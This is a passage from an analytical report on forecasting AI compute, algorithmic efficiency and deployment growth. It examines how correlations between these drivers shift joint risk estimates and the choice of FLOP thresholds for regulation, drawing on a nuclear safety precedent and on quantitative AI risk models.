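At first, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many are close in size to the largest run, because only models near the frontier are that large. By 2030, the number near the frontier hardly matters, and the total number of models matters much more. An analyst studying a threshold close to the frontier therefore needs to know how investment and concentration are linked. For a threshold far below the frontier, the link between investment and the total number of developers matters more.

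Deployment affected one correction to the scenarios. Epoch AI added up the electricity needed for all the training runs and found that the first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed too much. It therefore lowered the assumed cost of the largest 2030 cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. The revised median scenario still uses about 50 gigawatts for training, half of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects all AI to use by 2030.

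That half is hard to reconcile with the 30% training share that Kumar and Manning use for later years. At a 30% share, using 50 gigawatts for training would require about 167 gigawatts in total. This is possible, since the outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites range from 45 to 327 gigawatts, but it would require a much larger expansion of power supply. The aggressive scenario uses 700 gigawatts for training alone, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

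Neither forecast includes algorithmic efficiency. That is reasonable for estimating how many models a threshold in raw operations would cover, as long as efficiency does not change how much compute developers use for training. Epoch AI thinks it might increase or decrease that amount. If capabilities level off at some amount of effective compute, better algorithms would bring developers to that point sooner and investment would slow. Otherwise, better algorithms would make the next model more valuable and investment would speed up. Epoch AI finds some support for the second case in recent history, when efficiency and hardware spending seem to have grown together.

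Leaving efficiency out also limits what regulators can learn from the counts. A regulator can use a forecast of 150 models above 10^26 FLOP to estimate how many files to expect from developers, but not how dangerous the models will be or how many equally capable ones will fall below the threshold.

### Forecasts and observed counts

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of known models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, plus 22 models that are probably below that threshold but that Epoch AI could not rule out. The list is too early to test forecasts for the end of 2025 or for 2026, but it shows how much growth the 2028 forecast requires.

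GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model on the list, so developers added about 14 models a year up to mid-2025. Starting from 33 models, they would need to add about 20 a year to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range and about 78 a year to reach the top. If all 22 uncertain models were above the threshold, developers could reach the bottom of the range without adding models any faster than before.

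Later reporting suggests that the pace has increased, though it gives an expectation rather than a count. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months.

Epoch AI's median forecast of 10 models above the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2026 is even harder to check. Of the 33 models on the list, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have compute estimates above the threshold, and Epoch AI labels the Claude estimate speculative. Grok 4, which came out after the list, is the third model with an estimate above it. Eight listed models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate, so the true number could have been close to the forecast or well below it.

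The observed counts also depend on efficiency, even though the forecasts do not. When a developer publishes too little about its training, Epoch AI often estimates a language model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. This requires an assumption about how efficient the developer's algorithms are, and the estimate will be too high if they are more efficient than assumed. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute and found that it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are each estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an overestimate of that size would be enough to place them above the EU threshold by mistake.

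Faster efficiency growth could make a forecast of raw compute look more accurate than it is. Developers might train fewer models above the threshold than expected, but analysts who relied on benchmark scores to count those models would count too many, which would hide some of the error.

Kumar and Manning backtested their method on 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, so a good match shows only that the method can describe data it has already used. Epoch AI fitted its model to data up to 2022 and then predicted the number of new models in 2024. Across four thresholds, its predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when it used data only up to 2019. This is a fairer test, but Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly instead of calculating it from investment and hardware, so the test gives little evidence of whether the forecast handles the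 links between those inputs correctly.

Chip sales suggest that compute might also grow more slowly than either team expected. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The AI workloads in Kumar and Manning's first step can grow faster than chip sales if owners use their chips more heavily. But if workloads also grew only 2.5-fold a year, total compute after four years would be about a seventh of what 4.1-fold growth gives.

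Judging by Kumar and Manning's forecast, slower growth would cut the number of models above 10^25 FLOP by up to roughly half. If every training run were ten times smaller, the models above 10^25 FLOP would be the ones they now expect above 10^26, which is a little under half as many. Slower growth would shrink the runs by less than that.

The largest known training run also looks small compared with the trend. Grok 3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and 4.6-fold annual growth would have brought the largest run to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year later. Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. Growth in training runs has probably slowed somewhat, and developers are probably also publishing less of the information outsiders need to estimate their size.

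### Feedback between research and the economy

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) was an early attempt to calculate the growth of the drivers from their causes. Davidson wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* places three production functions (equations that calculate output from inputs) at the centre of the model, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research.

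Each equation takes capital, labour, effective compute and the current level of automation as inputs. Research output makes hardware and software more efficient, which increases effective compute. Larger training runs then automate more tasks, including research tasks, and some of the economy's extra output pays for more chips. The calculation repeats at each time step. Labour force growth is an external input.

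The equations have what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that a single number sets how easily one input can replace another. In a simple version with equal weights, where L is researchers' labour, E is effective compute and R is research input:

$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\theta} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\theta}\right]^{1/\theta}$$

If L and E both start at 1 and compute then rises tenfold, research input rises 4.3-fold when θ is 0.5, a value at which compute can replace researchers fairly easily. It rises 1.8-fold when θ is −1 and only 1.2-fold when θ is −4, because the shortage of researchers then limits the gain. The strength of the link from compute to efficiency therefore depends on θ, and no one needs to enter a correlation separately.

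The model also links compute, research and deployment through investment. At some point, people "wake up" to AI's economic potential and start to spend much more on it, which raises all three together. Very fast growth in one therefore tends to come with very fast growth in the others. The Gaussian copula from the previous section would understate how often this happens.

A single run of Davidson's model with his preferred settings gave 2040 as the year when AI could do all cognitive work. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a Monte Carlo median of 2045. In a model with this much feedback, setting every parameter to its median does not generally produce the median outcome. The single date is also unreliable because the range of outcomes is so wide. In one published set of runs, the 10th percentile is 2029 and the 90th is after 2100.

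In the same set of runs, the median transition from 20% automation of the economy to full automation takes 2.9 years, even though the median dates for the two milestones, 2038 and 2043, are five years apart. The 2.9-year figure is the median of the intervals measured within each run, while the five-year gap is the difference between the medians of two separate distributions. A regulator interested in the time between two events, such as a model becoming dangerous and its developer crossing a legal threshold, needs to measure the interval within each run, because subtracting median dates can mislead.

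Forecasting errors can also be linked. Since 2023, compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown faster than Davidson expected, and the model with updated data gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If one had grown faster than expected and the other more slowly, the errors would have partly cancelled and the date might have moved much less.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, builds a similar chain into a standard model of economic growth. Investment buys chips and funds hardware and software research, which together increase effective compute. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute, used to run finished models, determines how many "digital workers" can do them. Automation raises output, and the economy reinvests part of that output in AI.

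In *GATE*, training and deployment compete for the same effective compute, so one can grow at the other's expense within a year while both still grow over a decade. A hypothetical planner chooses total investment and how to split the compute, aiming to give people the highest consumption over time. Expanding capacity quickly costs the planner extra, so compute responds more slowly to good news.

Using a planner makes the equations easier to solve but makes dependence harder to study. In the standard version, the planner knows the future, so if AI turns out to automate work easily, the planner has already been investing heavily for years. Across runs with different assumptions about automation, compute and efficiency would therefore rise early in the favourable runs and stay low in the others. Real investors do not know which future they are in, so the true link between compute and efficiency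 should be weaker in the first few years.

An optional part of *GATE* lets investors start with uncertain beliefs about how much compute is needed for automation and revise them as they see results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce early investment. Another option lets the planner undervalue research whose benefits go partly to others, which slows hardware and software progress together.

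*GATE* does not model individual developers, because Epoch AI wanted to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI markets work. It can therefore project the total compute used for training but not how many companies will pass 10^26 FLOP. It also treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that is the same at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most gains from algorithmic progress grow with compute, *GATE* omits the most direct link between compute and algorithmic progress and includes only the slower link through research.

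### Automated research

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, focuses on what happens inside an AI company. It first estimates when AI will be able to do all of the company's coding. To do this, it extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, a measure like the one Kwa and colleagues used, and adjusts the trend for changes in compute, labour and the automation of research. It then simulates the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, and finally a period in which AI does all the research.

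Experiments link compute and efficiency, as in the research model of Whitfill and colleagues. Once AI writes all the code, further improvements in coding help less and less because experiment compute becomes the limit. But better research taste gets more out of each experiment. In the fastest runs, AI systems with better taste improve the next systems' taste quickly enough that progress keeps accelerating with no extra compute.

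The relation between compute and efficiency therefore changes during a run. Efficiency depends heavily on compute while experiments are the bottleneck, and much less if feedback from research taste becomes the main driver. An analyst who applied a correlation measured in the first period to the second would expect a cap on training compute to slow progress, when it might have little effect. A threshold that counts training operations would also be least informative in the second period.

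Deployment appears in the model mainly as AI doing AI research, and some recent evidence suggests this use is growing quickly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about once a month. Because this measures usage rather than improvement in the researchers' algorithms, it does not show how strong the feedback is.

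The forecasts depend heavily on the equations chosen for this feedback. An earlier model by the same team, used for the *AI 2027* scenario, put full automation of coding about three to five years sooner, a difference longer than a typical legislature takes to amend a law. The developers attribute most of the change to modelling automated research better, and say this mattered more than new data.

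One of the developers has also published adjustments for what the model leaves out. His simulations gave a 43% chance that AI would go from automating all coding to vastly outperforming the best humans within three years. He raised this to 60% by judgement, mainly because the model omits some links between deployment, compute and efficiency. It leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the wider economy, as well as the possibility that AI companies might switch to research that needs less compute.

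The model also has no separate input for training data. Instead, it in effect assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. The same developer thinks that modelling data separately would make the forecast date for automation somewhat later, and this was one of his reasons for moving his median from late 2030 to mid-2032.

### Which pairs of drivers each model links

In the table, "structural" means that an equation connects the two drivers. "Sampled" would mean that the simulation samples them jointly using a chosen correlation, and "ignored" means that the model does neither. No pair relies on sampling alone, so an agency that wanted a correlation from one of the structural models would have to run it many times and measure the correlation in the results.

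| Model | Compute and efficiency | Compute and deployment | Efficiency and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Ignored | Structural, but only as a fixed split of compute | Ignored |
| Epoch AI's count of notable models | Ignored | Ignored, apart from a manual check on electricity | Ignored |
| Full Takeoff Model | Structural | Structural | Structural |
| *GATE* | Structural, through research but not through scale | Structural | Structural |
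| AI Futures Model | Structural | Structural for AI research, ignored for customers | Structural for AI research, ignored for customers |

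## How much does correlation change a joint risk estimate?

None of the five forecasting models reports a correlation between drivers, but an analyst can still see how much one would matter by trying several values in an example. The illustrative example below covers three years. Its growth rates are plausible round numbers, and its correlations are guesses.

| Driver | Average growth over three years (orders of magnitude) | Standard deviation | Average per year | One standard deviation either side, per year |
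|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.80 | 0.45 | 4× | 2.8× to 5.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.44 | 0.60 | 3× | 1.9× to 4.8× |
| Deployment scale | 1.20 | 0.60 | 2.5× | 1.6× to 4.0× |

All three distributions are normal, and each run keeps the same yearly rates for the whole period. Adding the three growth figures gives an index of capability times use, which averages 4.44 orders of magnitude, or about 28,000-fold growth. Nobody has shown that harm rises in proportion to this index, so it is not a measure of risk. The outcome to watch is the index reaching 6.44, two orders of magnitude above its average.

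### Where the extra spread comes from

The chance of that outcome depends on the variance of the sum. Let d be how far a driver lands from its own average in one run, with subscripts C for compute, A for efficiency and D for deployment. Squaring the total deviation gives:

$$(d_C + d_A + d_D)^2 = d_C^2 + d_A^2 + d_D^2 + 2d_C d_A + 2d_C d_D + 2d_A d_D$$

Now average each term over all possible runs. The average of a squared deviation is that driver's variance, σ². The average product of two deviations is their covariance, which by the definition of correlation equals ρ times the two standard deviations. So:

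$$\mathrm{Var} = \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_D^2 + 2\rho_{CA}\sigma_C\sigma_A + 2\rho_{CD}\sigma_C\sigma_D + 2\rho_{AD}\sigma_A\sigma_D$$

If the drivers are independent, only the first three terms remain, so the variance is 0.2025 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.9225 and the standard deviation is 0.96. Setting every correlation to 0.5 adds 0.27 + 0.27 + 0.36 = 0.90 to the variance, which almost doubles it and raises the standard deviation to 1.35.

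| Correlations | Standard deviation of the index | Chance of passing the average by 1 order of magnitude | By 2 | By 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | 0.96 | 14.9% | 1.9% | 0.09% |
| All 0.5 | 1.35 | 22.9% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| All 1 | 1.65 | 27.2% | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| Compute and deployment −0.5, others zero | 0.81 | 10.8% | 0.7% | 0.01% |

Correlation matters more for outcomes further from the average. When it rises from zero to 0.5, the chance of growth exceeding the average by one order of magnitude is multiplied by 1.5, by two orders 3.7, and by three orders about 15. Because the distribution is symmetrical, growth equally far below the average becomes more likely by the same factors.

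The last row represents short-run competition for chips between training models and serving customers. A correlation of −0.5 is unlikely over three years, but it shows how a negative correlation would affect the estimate.

The increase depends on which pair is correlated. A correlation of 0.5 between efficiency and deployment alone raises the joint risk estimate from 1.9% to 3.9%, because these two have the largest standard deviations. The same correlation between compute and either of them raises it to 3.4%. However, the evidence on the link between efficiency and deployment is some of the weakest.

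### What a fast scenario is worth

In a fast scenario where every driver has its 90th-percentile growth, a value it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, the index reaches 6.55. The index itself has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 6.55 only if the drivers are perfectly correlated.

| Event | Independent | All correlations 0.5 | All correlations 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index passes the fast scenario | 1.4% | 5.9% | 10% |
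| All three drivers pass their own 90th percentile | 0.1% | 1.6% | 10% |

To get a true one-in-ten scenario, the analyst should set each driver at about its 77th percentile if the drivers are independent, or at about its 85th if their correlations are 0.5.

Correlation affects the probabilities of the events in the two rows very differently, even though the events sound similar. The index can pass 6.55 through enormous growth in efficiency alone, so a link between the drivers makes that event more likely but isn't necessary. The other event requires all three drivers to pass their own 90th percentiles at once. If the drivers are independent, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, and a correlation of 0.5 makes it sixteen times larger. A copula with tail dependence would generally raise it further.

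### When the correlation can be ignored

Correlation does not change the average of the index, which stays at 4.44 because averages add. The chance of passing that average also stays the same, at 50%. An agency that only wants a central projection in orders of magnitude can therefore leave correlation out.

This stops being true once the analyst turns the logarithms back into ordinary quantities. If the index has mean μ and variance σ², the average growth factor is:

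$$10^{\,\mu + \frac{\ln 10}{2}\sigma^2}$$

Average growth now depends on the variance, so correlation raises it. The average is about 10^5.5 with independent drivers and about 10^6.5 with correlations of 0.5, eleven times as much. Most of that increase comes from a few runs with extraordinary growth, which a normal distribution may not describe well. Still, anyone who estimates expected harm by multiplying drivers needs to know how they are linked, even if extreme outcomes are not the focus.

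Correlation also matters much less when one driver accounts for most of the variance. Suppose efficiency has a standard deviation of 0.95 and the other two drivers have 0.10 each. The total variance under independence is again 0.9225, so the chance of reaching 6.44 is still 1.9%. Correlations of 0.5 raise that chance to only 3.0%, and perfect correlation raises it to 4.1%.

Finally, correlations can cancel each other out. If compute has a correlation of 0.5 with efficiency and −0.5 with deployment, the two extra terms are 0.27 and −0.27, and the probability returns to 1.9%. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the drivers were independent would still get this particular probability right.

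### A wrong correlation or a wrong growth rate?

Published estimates of efficiency growth differ so much that the choice of average growth rate can matter more than the correlation. The example uses threefold growth a year, which gives a 1.9% chance of the index reaching 6.44 if the drivers are independent. Perfect correlation would raise that chance to 11.3%. Keeping the drivers independent but using Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate would raise the average index by 0.89 orders of magnitude and the chance to 12.5%. With Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold growth, the chance would be 0.15%.

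Ignoring correlations of 0.5 distorts this estimate as much as assuming that efficiency grows threefold a year when it grows 4.7-fold. An error in the spread can distort it just as much. If the standard deviation for efficiency should be 1.0 instead of 0.60, the estimate under independence is 5.5%.

These comparisons shift or widen the distribution while keeping everything else fixed. They may slightly exaggerate the problem, because the original spread already includes sixfold growth as a fairly unusual case. The errors can also combine. Sixfold efficiency growth and correlations of 0.5 together give a 20.6% chance, eleven times the original figure.

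Correlation affects the chance that all three drivers are fast more than faster efficiency growth does, which is the reverse of the result for the total. If efficiency grows sixfold a year on average and the original 90th-percentile levels are kept, efficiency passes its level 58% of the time, and the chance that all three drivers pass theirs is 0.6% if they are independent. With the original growth rates and correlations of 0.5, that chance is 1.6%. Research on growth rates is therefore more useful for estimating a total, but research on dependence may be more useful for estimating how likely all three drivers are to be fast together.

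### Three control rods

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, because a reactor's safety depends on its backup systems not all failing at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, estimated the probability of a core melt in American reactors. It used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. If those failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, and a few backups can make an accident look almost impossible.

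The Commission then asked an outside group to examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, singled out its estimate for three adjacent control rods, which stop the nuclear chain reaction, failing together. WASH-1400 had used two models. In the lower one, the rods failed independently. In the upper one, all of them failed on 1% of the occasions when any one did. Taking 10^-4 as the failure probability of a single rod, which fits the published result, the models give:

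$$P_{\text{lower}} = (10^{-4})^3 = 10^{-12}, \qquad P_{\text{upper}} = 0.01 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$$

WASH-1400 took the geometric mean of the independent estimate and the upper one, which gave 10^-9, a thousand times lower than the upper estimate. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurdly low, and noted that using a normal distribution instead of a lognormal one would have given a result near 10^-6.

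Operating experience also pointed to a higher figure for the whole emergency shutdown system. The Commission's staff counted one such system, found inoperable during a test in Germany, in 659 reactor-years. Assuming monthly tests, a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average:

$$\frac{1}{659} \times \frac{2}{52} \approx 6 \times 10^{-5}$$

This is the estimated chance that the system would not work when needed, and it was four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate.

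Engineers call such linked breakdowns common-cause failures. A standard way to include them is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures also disables all the similar ones. For n components that each fail with probability p:

$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx [(1-\beta)p]^n + \beta p$$

WASH-1400's upper model amounts to a β of 0.01. Adding a fourth rod would cut the chance of all the rods failing independently from about 10^-12 to 10^-16, but the chance of them failing from a shared cause would stay at 10^-6, so the total risk would barely change. In the three-driver example, correlations of 0.5 affect the chance of joint fast growth about as much as a β of 0.15. Assuming independence causes a much smaller error there because each event has a probability of 10%, compared with 0.01% for a rod failure.

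β covers what the analyst has not managed to explain. Guidance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) defines common-cause failures as dependent failures whose causes the logic model does not explicitly include. If the analyst knows the cause, it belongs in the model.

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 disabled several safety systems that should have been independent, partly because workers had broken the rules for keeping their cables apart. Seven of eleven pressure-relief valves failed early on, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. WASH-1400 later treated the failure of those four as a random event with an average waiting time of five and a half hours, which implied a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. But the valves shared a supply of compressed air, and frequent use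 had emptied it. Lewis and colleagues objected that a probability calculated without considering that cause was wrong.

Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed WASH-1400, could not tell whether its overall probability of a core melt was too high or too low, since the study also gave operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency. They were certain only that its error bands were too narrow. EPRI's reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, argued that the study's numerical results were optimistic by less than a factor of 4 at most, and were probably pessimistic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. For growth in AI compute, efficiency and deployment, this precedent is a good reason to distrust a tiny joint probability obtained by multiplication, but a weaker reason to think that a complete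 risk estimate must be too low.

### Dependence in quantitative AI risk models

AI risk modellers have borrowed fault trees from nuclear safety and face the same problem of dependence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, lists the links between the steps of a scenario among the obstacles to quantifying AI risk. Only a few publications have tried to quantify it. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), describes two main approaches: SaferAI's method of quantifying scenarios, and Bayesian networks for setting risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others, and each quantity has a probability distribution conditional on those that point to it.

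SaferAI uses Bayesian networks as well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates yearly harm from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states.

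An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. Instead of assuming that the steps are independent, Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given success in the one before:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times P(s_3 \mid s_2) \times \dots$$

Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of getting into a network. Someone skilled enough to do that may then have a 50% chance of running malicious code there, compared with 30% for all attackers. Multiplying 40% by 50% gives a 20% chance of doing both, while using the 30% figure would give 12%. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well experts keep the condition in mind, which becomes difficult when an attack uses the same tactic several times.

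The factors are also linked through the AI system's benchmark score. The experts estimate each factor for several levels of AI capability, and the network uses the relevant score as an input to all of them. A more capable system can therefore raise the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage together. Capability plays a similar role here to investment in the shared-factor models described earlier.

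In each run, the simulation also picks one expert and draws all the factors from that person's answers. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of the four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. Using one expert per run gives a sixteenfold increase in half the runs and no increase in the rest, for an average of 8.5-fold. Picking an expert separately for each factor would lower the average to 5.1-fold, because most runs would mix the two experts' answers.

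Murray and colleagues say they do not measure the covariance between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although a better chance should attract more people. Suppose, for illustration, that there are either 100 or 300 attackers making one attempt each, and that the chance of success is either 1% or 5%, with equal odds for each value. The expected number of successful attacks is 6 if the two are independent and 8 if the high values always occur together. As with the average growth factor in the three-driver example, leaving out the correlation changes the expected value as well as the extremes.

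The methodology describes copulas as an option when modellers cannot identify a cause, but SaferAI left them out for simplicity and added shared causes to the network instead. SaferAI also assumes that alternative routes to the same goal are independent unless they share steps, which probably overstates the risk. An attacker with two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, gets through 51% of the time. If the same defences block both routes, the figure could be as low as 30%. Assuming independence therefore tends to understate the risk when the attacker needs several things to go right, and to overstate it when any one of them is enough.

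The missing links could matter in practice. Murray and colleagues found that none of the four factors in their cyber models explained the spread in total risk on its own, whereas a single dominant factor would have made correlation unimportant. But other choices, such as who provides the estimates, may matter more. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, while language models simulating experts did so for all nine scenarios. In the scenario both groups assessed, the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times higher than the language models'. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

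Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks to help set thresholds under uncertainty. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* asks experts what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and median expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold.

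A conditional damage estimate assumes that the capability exists, so it does not require an estimate of how likely the capability is. A regulator who wants the total risk needs that probability, but cannot always just multiply it by the damage estimate. If the growth in compute and efficiency that makes the capability available also makes access to AI cheaper and wider, the damage could be higher than an estimate based on today's level of use.

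## How does the choice of method change the threshold?

A regulator has to turn estimates like these into a single FLOP threshold. If the threshold is too high, developers can train a dangerous model without crossing it. If it is too low, developers of harmless models must test and report on them. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, warns that a low threshold would select too many models for scrutiny each year, while a high one could become "decorative".

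Unneeded scrutiny also takes up the regulator's time. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will be above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Every rule for choosing a threshold depends on a political judgement about how many harmless models are worth checking to avoid missing one harmful one.

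The figures below use the made-up growth distributions from the three-driver example. They illustrate how the rules behave and are not recommendations for where to set a threshold.

### A line with a 5% chance of a miss

Under the stochastic rule, the regulator sets a limit on the chance of a miss and picks the highest threshold that stays within it. A lower threshold would burden more harmless developers than the limit requires.

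Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms, and the law has to last three years. If efficiency improves by G orders of magnitude in that time, the compute the capability will need, N, is:

$$\log_{10} N = 26 - G$$

G averages 1.44 with a standard deviation of 0.60, so the central estimate of N is 10^24.56, or about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A threshold set there has an even chance of being too high. In a normal distribution, 95% of outcomes fall below the average plus 1.645 standard deviations, which here is 2.43. The threshold with a 5% chance of being too high is therefore 10^23.57, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

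The extra caution lowers the threshold almost tenfold. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP costs about $260,000, and cheaper chips would cut that to roughly $100,000 by the end of the three years. Many start-ups and university groups could afford such a run, so the threshold would cover developers that a high threshold is supposed to spare.

### Gains that shrink on smaller runs

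The calculation assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found evidence in small models that some gains grow with compute. If they do, an improvement measured at 10^26 FLOP helps less when training a smaller model.

Let the gain shrink by 0.3 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude below 10^26. A developer who trains at 10^24.56 FLOP now gets a gain of only 1.44 − 0.43 = 1.01, which is not enough to make up for 1.44 orders of magnitude of missing compute. The developer has to train a larger model, and the algorithms work better at that size. If d is the distance below 10^26 at which the gain exactly makes up for the missing compute:

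$$d = G - 0.3d \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{G}{1.3}$$

For the average gain, d is 1.11, and the central line is about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3.6 × 10^24. The line with a 5% chance of a miss rises by a larger factor, from 3.7 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^24, because it starts further from 10^26 and so the shrinkage moves it more.

Relying on that higher line would be risky. The 0.3 is a little below the exponent of 0.4 that Gundlach and colleagues found for Transformers against LSTMs, but they also found that improvements since 2017 help about equally at every scale. If the next three years' gains follow that pattern, the line at 1.4 × 10^24 has a 24% chance of a miss.

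By contrast, a correlation between the growth rates of compute and efficiency does not change either threshold. The law counts raw operations, so N depends on how good the algorithms are, not on how fast the largest runs grow. Compute growth mainly affects the other error, by determining how many models exceed the threshold. The correlation therefore matters mainly to a regulator worried about both errors occurring together.

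### A line that works on every path

Under the scenario rule, the regulator chooses a threshold that performs acceptably on every path, however likely each path is. For example, efficiency might grow 1.9-fold, threefold or 4.8-fold a year (one standard deviation below the average, the average, and one above). After three years, the capability would need 1.4 × 10^25, 3.6 × 10^24 or 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP respectively, so the highest threshold without a miss on any path is 9.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

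Only the fastest path affects this answer. Using Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate for that path would lower the line to 4.6 × 10^23, and Ho's personal best guess of tenfold would lower it to 10^23. Choosing the fastest path therefore amounts to choosing the acceptable chance of a miss. If the distribution in the example is right, the line at 9.1 × 10^23 has a 16% chance of a miss, which can't be seen from the scenarios. An analyst who put the fast path at the 95th percentile would get 3.7 × 10^23, the same line as under the stochastic rule.

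The methods stop agreeing once a second uncertain driver matters. Suppose harm depends on capability multiplied by use, and the regulator has already allowed for average growth in use. Only departures from that average then affect the line, and their standard deviation is also 0.60. With ρ for the correlation between efficiency and deployment, the line with a 5% chance of a miss, T, is:

$$\log_{10} T = 24.56 - 1.645\sqrt{0.60^2 + 0.60^2 + 2\rho \times 0.60 \times 0.60}$$

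| How the analyst treats efficiency and deployment | Line (FLOP) | Chance of a miss if the true correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, independent | 1.5 × 10^23 | 9% |
| Simulation, correlation of 0.5 | 7.1 × 10^22 | 5% |
| Fast scenario, both at their 95th percentiles | 3.9 × 10^22 | 3% |

Independent draws give a threshold twice the correct value, and the bundled scenario gives one a little over half the correct value. As with the joint risk estimate, the choice of growth rate can matter more. Replacing Patel and Han's yearly gain with Ho and colleagues' would lower any of these thresholds by a factor of more than 50.

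### Minimax regret

Sometimes no threshold is acceptable on every path. Suppose the regulator also requires, to spare harmless developers, that the threshold always be at least a tenth of the compute the capability needs. The threshold must then be at least 1.4 × 10^24 on the slow path but no higher than 9.1 × 10^23 on the fast path.

The analyst can still choose a line in such cases by using minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of a line on a given path is how much worse it does than the best line for that path. The analyst finds each line's largest regret across all the paths and chooses the line whose largest regret is smallest.

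The rule requires a penalty for each error. Suppose the penalty is four points for a threshold one order of magnitude too high and one point for a threshold one order of magnitude too low, and that it scales in proportion to the error in orders of magnitude. The best threshold on each path has no penalty, so a threshold's penalty on a path equals its regret.

| Line (FLOP) | Slow path | Central path | Fast path | Largest regret |
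|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 0.16 | 1.76 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| 3.6 × 10^24 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 9.1 × 10^23 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.20 |

The rule selects a threshold of 1.6 × 10^24, where the regrets on the slow and fast paths are equal. Its main attraction is that it requires no probabilities, but the result depends heavily on which extremes the analyst includes. Adding a path with tenfold yearly efficiency growth would lower the threshold to 2.7 × 10^23, and excluding that path as far-fetched would itself be a judgement about probability.

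With a probability distribution and the same penalties, the analyst can instead choose the threshold that minimises the average penalty. Raising the threshold slightly adds four points per order of magnitude if it is too high and removes one if it is too low. These effects balance when the chance of a miss is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, which puts the threshold at 1.1 × 10^24. By the same formula, a 5% limit on the chance of a miss treats a miss as 19 times as bad as an equal error in the other direction. A regulator who chose 5% because statisticians often use it would be making that judgement without realising it.

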